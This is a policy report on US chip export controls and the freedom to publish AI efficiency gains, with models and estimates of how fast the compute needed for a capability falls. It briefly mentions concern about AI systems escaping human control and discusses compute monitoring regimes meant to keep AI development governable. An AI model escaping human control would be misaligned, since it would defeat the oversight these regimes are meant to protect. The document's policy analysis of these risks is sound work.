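# Publishing AI Efficiency Gains While Controlling the Chips

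## How chips can be controlled while algorithms are published

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow other countries' progress in advanced AI, especially China's, by restricting the chips used to train it. Researchers in America and elsewhere have remained largely free to publish their training methods, including methods that make training cheaper. Chip controls work by making computation scarce, so publishing methods that need less of it makes the controls less effective.

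### Training compute and efficiency gains

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which contain very large sets of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters step by step as it processes data. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions on decimal numbers. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and developers measure a training run by its total FLOP. The total grows with the number of parameters, the volume of data and the number of passes over that data. "Compute" usually refers to all this calculation, and also to the chips that perform it.

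A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it never idled. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months, growing 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies spending more on larger clusters of chips. They spent more because extra compute improves models fairly predictably. A model's error on its training task falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow, although particular skills can still appear suddenly.

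A developer can get a better model by buying more chips or by finding a better method. Suppose the standard method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to score 80 per cent on a test, and a researcher finds a change that halves the compute needed for that score. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a method gets from a given amount of compute, has then doubled. For anyone aiming at that score, the discovery has the same effect as doubling their chips. A lab that had lost half its chips to an export rule could use it to reach the score as quickly as before.

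If the researcher then describes the change in a paper, in open code or in a new model's technical report, that is an efficiency disclosure, and any lab that reads it can try to use it. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, spread this way after Google researchers described it in a 2017 paper. Sastry and colleagues count it among the breakthroughs that let developers get significantly more from the same compute and data.

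### Why policy settled on hardware

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, and a government could in principle try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest for a government to control, because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

Data centres for training the most capable models are easy to detect because they are so large. They link tens of thousands of chips and can draw dozens of megawatts. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips that would use more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such a site can cost billions of dollars, needs permits and a large power supply, and is usually visible in satellite images. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a regulator who finds one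 still does not know what the owner runs on it.

Chips and algorithms differ most in excludability, or how easily an owner can keep others from using them. Whoever holds a chip can deny others access, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that is busy with one party's work cannot do another's at the same time. A company can also keep a method secret, but once the method is published, anyone can download the paper and share it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Patents, contracts and criminal law limit copying somewhat, but only weakly across borders. Sastry and colleagues also worry that rules on information would mainly handicap law-abiding domestic researchers, while foreign researchers and those who ignore the law carried on.

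Chips are also easy to count, and an inspector can check the speed, memory size and bandwidth of each chip model. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. The computation used in a training run can also be counted, so a law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which a legal duty applies.

The AI chip supply chain has several hardware chokepoints, places with so few suppliers that a government can restrict what passes through. NVIDIA, an American company, has over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes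 these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Further down the chain, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud services through which most AI developers outside China rent their chips.

Some of these companies are foreign, but US export regulations can still apply to what they make. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of those regulations, a foreign-made item can fall under American control if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools can therefore need an American licence.

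The US government used this leverage on 7 October 2022, with a rule that barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and strictly controlled the equipment and software China would need to make comparable chips itself. The combined policy dates from this rule, since the freedom to publish was already decades old. The government has revised the chip controls several times since, most recently with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries.

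The case for controlling hardware depends on the state of the chip industry, which can change. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses twenty ways of monitoring or restricting AI through its chips and concludes that the window in which concentrated manufacturing makes them workable is narrowing. Chips that meter their own FLOP, for example, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari also lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to this approach.

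### What the law leaves open

Algorithms stayed open partly because nobody had a good way to restrict them. Keeping them open has also been deliberate policy since the Cold War.

In the early 1980s, the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use and directed a small but significant part of its intelligence effort at universities and federal laboratories. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication were only a minor route. In a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1985), officials described a "widespread concern" that efforts to stop the leaks could restrain the open exchange of basic science.

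The administration settled the question with the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), or National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. When national security requires control, the government uses classification, and a federal agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant. Unclassified work stays unrestricted unless a statute, such as nuclear secrecy law, provides otherwise.

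NSDD-189 applies only to federally funded research at universities, colleges and laboratories, but much of the work on training efficiency now happens inside companies. Companies' papers are protected by the export regulations, which apply the same principle to anyone who publishes.

As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations do not cover published information or software. Unclassified technology counts as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is distributing it at a conference open to the interested public. Before publication, an author may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the author intends to make it public if they accept it. The materials an author may send this way expressly include "algorithms".

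A second exemption covers unpublished results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The main condition is that they are free to publish them. A sponsor may review the paper to protect patent rights or to check that it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. If the researchers accept broader restrictions on publication, they lose the exemption for as long as those restrictions last. They can voluntarily submit the work for US government review and keep the exemption, provided they release the work in line with the outcome. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that research intended for publication needs no licence, whether or not a journal accepts it.

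A researcher who halves the FLOP a model needs can post the method online, and an engineer in Beijing can download it the same day. Neither needs a licence to do this, but the chips the engineer would like to run it on do require one.

If a company instead decides to keep a research result proprietary, the result becomes "subject to" the export regulations, which means the government can restrict how it is shared. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's guide for university counsel, explains that whether sharing it requires a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. The research exemption also does not cover controlled technology that someone gives researchers so that they can do the research.

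A transfer can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and a conversation or a look at the code can count as a release. A lab may therefore need a licence to explain an unpublished method to a Chinese engineer on its own staff, even though it could publish the same method to the whole world without one.

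Publishing something does not always exempt it from the export regulations. Published encryption software is still covered unless it meets extra conditions, and so are files posted online that are ready to run on a machine that makes firearms. The exemption is thus a policy choice, and the Commerce Department could try to add another exception for AI training methods, though the courts might strike it down.

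In 2018 the US government considered export controls on new technologies, including AI. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) reported fears that the controls would prevent companies and academics from working with important foreign specialists. The large controls that came four years later applied to chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond hardware. DW reported that it ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens, so it disabled both models worldwide. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The order, which the department lifted on 30 June, covered the use of two finished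 models and did not restrict published methods.

NSDD-189 is still in force, though Mayer Brown sees signs that it is weakening. Funding agencies now ask universities for more information about foreign ties and require research-security programmes, and a bill introduced in 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research done jointly with certain Chinese institutions. Measures like these limit whom researchers can work with but do not stop anyone from posting a method online.

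### Relative and absolute goals

Whether this arrangement can last depends on what the chip controls are supposed to achieve. A relative goal is to keep a rival behind the leader, whatever level both have reached. An absolute goal is to prevent certain actors from gaining a specified dangerous capability, such as expert help with building a biological weapon. Officials have both in mind. According to Sastry and colleagues, the 2022 controls were meant to slow the technological advance of geopolitical adversaries, which is a relative goal. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2026 rule on remote access by naming particular dangers, including more effective weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. Preventing these sounds closer to an absolute goal.

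The combination is stable for a given goal if chip controls keep achieving that goal while researchers keep publishing efficiency gains. Both the leader and the rival can use published methods, so a tenfold lead in chips can remain a tenfold lead even as training needs less compute, and the relative goal of staying ahead may still be met. The absolute goal of keeping a capability out of the rival's reach is more vulnerable. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement halves each year, a rival limited to 10²⁵ FLOP can reach it during the fourth year.

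## What the theory predicts when training gets cheaper

When someone publishes a cheaper way to train AI, both a leading developer and a rival short of chips can use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple formal model of what each gains. The model is adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examined methods that let developers train on less data.

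### From money to performance

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on compute for one training run. How many operations this buys depends on hardware price-performance, which Pilz and colleagues write as a function f_h. The compute budget b, in FLOP, is

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then turns that compute into performance p:

p = f_a(b)

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error on test data. Putting the first formula into the second gives

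p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Pilz and colleagues call f_c compute investment efficiency, or compute efficiency for short. It rises as chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same i yields a higher p next year than now. The two gains multiply, so if each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations and better methods cut the operations needed to a third, the cost of a given result falls 4.2-fold. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

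Chip controls lower f_h for a buyer who has to smuggle chips or use slower ones, because that buyer gets fewer operations per dollar. Publishing an efficiency gain raises f_a for everyone who can use the method, including that buyer.

On a graph of performance against spending, f_c is a rising curve, and an efficiency gain moves the whole curve up and to the left. A given level of performance then costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). Because both effects come from the same shift, a published method that produces one also produces the other.

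### Why the leader arrives first

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor who pushes the frontier, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual with very little compute. Each one's spending stays constant, but the performance each can get for that spending rises in steps. A model gains "capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, which nobody can reach at the start. The large investor gets capability X after the first step, the smaller company after the second, and the individual after the third. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter version of the argument by Heim and Pilz, adds a more dangerous capability Y, which the large investor reaches at about the time the smaller company reaches X.

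The order follows from everyone being on the same curve, where whoever uses the most compute is always furthest along. Suppose the leader has 100 times the follower's compute and required compute falls 3-fold a year. The follower reaches each new level about 4.2 years after the leader, since 3^4.2 is roughly 100. The leader also advances by a factor of 100 during those years, so the follower reaches the next level 4.2 years late as well.

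In practice, leaders have also raised their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Rising budgets extend their lead further than efficiency gains alone would.

In this model, chip controls can meet a relative goal and still fail at an absolute one. The policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar distinction between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build the largest clusters.

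### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Even the leader's advantage is less secure than this suggests, because each further improvement in a model takes more compute than the last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the standard formula for a language model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = A·C^−α + L₀

C is training compute adjusted for better methods, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to past training runs. α is set to 0.155, which is so small that halving the removable part of the error takes nearly 90 times the compute.

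They then compare a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). If S is this shared growth and g the leader's extra growth from spending, the difference in loss after t years is

gap = A·(S^t·C₀)^−α − A·((S·g)^t·C₀)^−α

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster. The gap therefore widens, peaks and then closes, even though the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially. With Gundlach and colleagues' numbers, the peak comes a little over three years after the two started level. With a smaller α, from an older study of scaling, it takes about ten years. They call the period of large advantage a possible "governance window", in which regulators have only a few developers to deal with.

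A small difference in loss can matter a great deal, so chip controls could still achieve the relative goal even as the gap in loss shrinks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group with two new co-authors, shows that the result depends on how one measures capability. It proves that the gap shrinks to nothing in the long run on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally persists unless the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which rises by only a fixed amount when the compute, C, is squared.

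The same AI system can look different on the two kinds of measure. Say a coding agent works through a long task in steps and one mistake ruins the result. If each step fails with probability ε, the number of steps n it can complete with probability q is roughly

n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

A follower's agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. A leader's agent that gets 99.9 per cent right has the same chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps. Someone who checks the work after every step will hardly notice the difference, but someone who wants to hand over a week's work will pay for the better agent.

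Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls can sustain a lasting gap where open-ended performance matters, and otherwise work as a delay. Many dangerous capabilities look like the second case. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen, a better one may add little to the harm, while followers continue to catch up. Direct contests are an exception, since a tiny edge can decide who wins. In algorithmic trading, for example, a slightly faster system can take most of the profit. A military rivalry might be partly like this, in which case a narrow lead would still be very valuable.

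These results are about the long run. A gap that eventually closes may widen for years first, and an export rule written for the next five years could fall entirely within the period when the gap is widening.

### When efficiency gains spread unevenly

Pilz and colleagues also assume that everyone gets the same improvements, but leaders have become less willing to share them. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent discovery, but more slowly, so a follower's curve rises more slowly than the leader's. Fogelson and colleagues find that, on measures with an upper limit, this only delays convergence, as long as some shared progress continues.

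Even a published method may help the leader more than its followers. The gain from a scale-dependent innovation grows with the size of the training run, so a change that saves nine-tenths of the compute in a huge run might save half in a small one. A follower restricted to small clusters could gain little from the method.

The theoretical model assumes that actors can use only what they train themselves, but followers can also benefit from models trained by others. When a developer releases open weights (parameters anyone may download and run), a follower can use the model without paying to train it. Stealing the parameters has the same effect. The follower can then adapt the model by fine-tuning it (training it further), which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to Ansari.

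### How long a gap of 500-fold lasts

To see how much the speed of progress matters, suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. That is within the range where treaty drafters have proposed to ban training outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such proposals, lists bans starting at 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

The actor to worry about has sixteen chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100. In the draft treaty of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sixteen H100s is the largest cluster anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. They cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in real training might average 40 per cent of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster delivers

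16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year

The capability needs 500 times as much. If nothing changed, the owner would have to run the chips for 500 years. But if the compute required falls by a factor g each year, the requirement after t years is 10²⁶/g^t. Setting this equal to 2 × 10²³ and solving for t gives

t = ln(500)/ln(g)

The table uses three values of g. The lowest and highest are the ends of the range of published estimates that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites for the yearly fall. The last column uses the same formula for a different case, the delay to a rival when an export rule cuts its chip supply to a tenth.

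| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until sixteen chips are enough | Years of delay from a tenfold cut in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The training run would then take another year. The cluster's owner could shorten the wait slightly by buying more chips. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, doubling the cluster saves less than eight months. The last column shows the effect of a government taking away nine-tenths of a rival's chips. At the fastest rate, even this drastic measure delays the rival by only about seven months.

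The calculation assumes that the compute requirement falls at a constant rate and has no floor. Progress could slow, or stop once researchers have found the best methods. If no method could produce the capability with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the sixteen chips would always need 50 years. Scale-dependent gains would also slow the fall as the requirement approached the size of small runs. The wait could also be shorter than calculated, because the example holds the chips fixed. If an actor had a fixed budget of $500,000 and chips' operations per dollar grew 1.4-fold each year, the actor would close the gap in 4.3 years at the 3-fold rate. All these figures assume training from scratch, so an actor would not have to wait any longer if another developer released open weights with the capability.

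### Barnett's closing window

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided to. He has in mind the kind of restraint set out in a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the same institute. States would ban training above a compute threshold, move every sizeable cluster of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that undermined the scheme. People could keep using existing models.

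A compute threshold works only if training a dangerous model takes more compute than the threshold allows and a cluster large enough for inspectors to know about. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions. Developers can eventually train a dangerous model on a monitored cluster without exceeding the threshold, so the authorities have to lower the threshold, which they can at least do by amending a treaty or statute. Dangerous training also becomes feasible on clusters nobody monitors, which is a harder problem.

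Inspectors can respond by monitoring smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues point out that if required compute falls 3-fold a year, the minimum cluster size that is monitored must fall at the same rate. Starting from sixteen H100s, the threshold would fall to about five chips after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes from the model of Pilz and colleagues that the amount of monitored compute has to expand or start out large.

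Toner compares cheaper training to a nuclear bomb that needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

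Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose control and rates five of them "almost impossible" to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress. The ratings are his judgement, but this one is hard to dispute, because a government cannot take back a published method the way it can seize chips or send inspectors back into a data centre. Stopping further progress would keep the compute needed for training from falling more, but would not bring it back up.

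People might not notice when the compute needed to train a dangerous model has fallen too far, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Waiting to find out is risky. Training a dangerous model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and once it exists, its developer cannot prove to other states that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing ways to monitor how chips are used, requiring companies to report on capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China.

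None of these steps would slow efficiency gains. Barnett's programme introduces research restrictions only once governments have decided on restraint, when he expects some would be needed for it to last more than a few months. Until then it works on hardware, where the formula above shows that even large reductions gain limited time. Better tracking would still help, since a government cannot enforce any threshold without knowing where the chips are.

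The argument is strongest for someone who thinks one dangerous model anywhere would be a catastrophe. Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept less assurance. The measures also go well beyond the goal of the American chip controls, which is to stay ahead and could be met even if the lead shrank.

### Whether early access buys enough time for defence

One reply is that a dangerous capability does less harm if society has prepared for it. The leader develops the capability first, which leaves time to prepare before others catch up. Heim and Pilz call this interval the "critical period", and Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". During it, the leader could use its own models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models exploit them. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies improve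 their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It urges societies to also reduce the harm from capabilities that do spread.

On this view, even a temporary delay is worth having. Toner favours limited efforts to slow the spread of a capability and better forecasts of which dangers are coming, because both lengthen the buffer. She rejects trying to keep a capability away from bad actors indefinitely.

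This idea had a practical trial in cybersecurity in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, was to give defenders "a head start". About 50 large companies took part, and Anthropic also set out to scan thousands of open-source projects.

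The model found many flaws, but repairing them took longer. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to sorting them and releasing fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to understand why. Part of the delay is deliberate. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch is available if that comes sooner, to give users time to update.

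Ninety days is a large part of the buffer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put that gap at six to seven months in October 2026. On general capability, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months since January. These gaps are far shorter than the 5.7 years in the worked example because open-weight developers have many more than sixteen chips, and anyone can use what they release.

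Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that the model GLM 5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases of the browser. Defenders therefore need to install fixes quickly as well as find flaws first, and a lead in AI does not ensure that hospitals, for example, update their computers.

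Still, defenders probably do better in software than in most areas, since a repaired flaw stays repaired. Anthropic hopes for a "permanent advantage for defenders". Scher and colleagues accept that it may eventually be possible to harden all critical systems, but expect a dangerous period before that happens. They also think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

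Biology is often suggested as a field where better models may not be enough for defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Defence would then depend on things like DNA screening and vaccine factories, which take years to build.

How well the leader can defend also depends on who is attacking. Its advantage is greatest against individuals and small groups, whom chip controls can hardly reach. The advantage is much smaller against a well-funded state and may disappear near a performance ceiling, although a leader with more chips could still run more copies of its models.

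Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not be enough, and writes that she would be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is less hopeful about systems that escape human control. Barnett also worries about those systems, and about models that could speed up AI research and so shorten every later buffer.

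## How fast the compute needed for a capability is falling

The sixteen-chip example depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement falls each year, and Barnett cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. Researchers can't observe this rate directly, so they infer it from released models, using each model's training compute, release date and some measure of capability. Companies often keep the compute secret, and models reach top scores on most tests within a few years, so the datasets are small and contain a good deal of guesswork.

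Anson Ho, who worked on several of the estimates, describes two ways to estimate the fall in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. With few points, this can give absurd answers, such as a 30,000-fold fall in required compute in a year. The other is to write an equation that links compute, capability and time, and fit it to a whole dataset. This uses more of the data, but gives a wrong answer if the equation is wrong.

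### The 3-fold estimate

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an equation to language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about 3-fold a year, halving roughly every eight months. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later work that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

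People often quote the 3-fold figure without its margin of error. After an update to the data, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The equation also wrongly assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

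Still, other evidence points to the compute needed for a capability falling several-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated 3-fold a year, with an interval from 2-fold to 40-fold. A simpler check is to compare GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. They used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. This implies that methods improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year, depending on how one converts the higher score into compute.

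### Why later estimates reach 60-fold

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Scher, the lead author of the treaty draft with the sixteen-chip limit. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. Frontier progress is how much new methods would improve the best models if compute stayed fixed. It is harder to measure because someone has to work out how an old method would have performed with an amount of compute that nobody gave it at the time.

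Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress. A follower knows that the goal is attainable and may know roughly how the leader got there. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. A leader gains less from distillation because there is not yet a stronger model to learn from.

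Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models that set a new low for compute between 2023 and 2025. At the median level, compute fell 16-fold per year. Scher also averaged the results across levels, using weights chosen by judgement, and got 57-fold per year, rounded to 60-fold in the paper's title.

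One score level, where the estimated fall was 30,000-fold a year, raises the average a lot. Among the models with a usable compute estimate, the first to reach that level was xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 had reached it earlier, plausibly with less, but Scher had no good estimate for o1 and left it out. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week after Grok 3, matched it with far less compute, but training methods had not improved that much in a week. Without this level, the weighted average falls to about 25-fold a year.

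One reader objected that the result depended on including Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which also used a lot of compute. Scher removed both models and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median, and the reader withdrew the claim. Other objections remained. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and newer models often spend more computation on each answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it was. Still, the two made fairly similar forecasts for the next year's fall, with Scher predicting 20-fold and the reader about 13-fold.

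The choice of test also matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many tests on a single scale so researchers can compare old and new models that never took the same test. In their main approach, the researchers first compared models that share a design but differ in size, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. They then attributed any remaining improvement in later models to better methods. This gave a 6-fold yearly fall in the compute needed, but the first step relied on just twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. When the researchers instead tracked the compute needed to reach fixed capability levels, as Scher did, they found a yearly fall of about 10-fold.

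They also left distilled models out of the main analysis, because part of the compute behind such a model was used to train its teacher. Scher included them, which makes more sense when the concern is a dangerous capability spreading, since a follower will use a teacher if one is available. Excluding them is better for estimating how fast the leader can advance.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
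|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (across model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct method | Fixed capability levels | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (across estimates) |
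| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 (across score levels) |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | As above |
| Ho, personal guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The source of such large gains is unclear. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly fall would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency. Ho points out that the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. He suspects that much of it came from better training data, including text generated by other models. Experiments on individual methods suggest that some may also come from innovations that help more at larger scales. In that case, efficiency improved partly because companies were building bigger models.

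If Ho's guess is right, the sixteen-chip cluster closes its 500-fold gap in 2.7 years. His 80 per cent interval implies a wait of between 1.6 and nine years. A government planning around this does not yet have the evidence to know whether the gap will close within one presidential term or two.

### The price of running a model

Some of the fastest declines people quote are in the cost of using AI rather than training it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each score at each date on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna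 did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

A developer trains a model once, and the compute this takes depends on the model's size and the amount of training data. Every answer then takes further compute, which depends on the model's size and the length of the answer. Training compute can fall while the compute per answer rises. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and was more capable, but it took more compute to use because it wrote much longer answers. A developer can also do the reverse and train a small model for longer than usual, which takes more training compute but reduces the compute needed for every later answer.

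Prices also depend on hardware costs and profit margins. In a summary of their report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) note that the cost of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer.

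*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To try to isolate the technical part of that decline, it looked only at open models, which many companies can offer and which therefore sell at close to cost, and took out the falling price of hardware. A decline of about 3-fold a year remained.

That matches the 2024 estimate for pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the two with a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and all three imply that costs halve every six to eight months. But one of the three is about running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

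The 13-fold figure therefore does not belong in the formula for how long sixteen chips remain too few to train a dangerous model. It matters more after a model is trained, because a country short of chips can serve more users as each answer takes less compute.

### What 809 models show

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most detailed study so far. It examines how much of a model's performance comes from compute, from progress that all developers share, and from techniques that only one company has.

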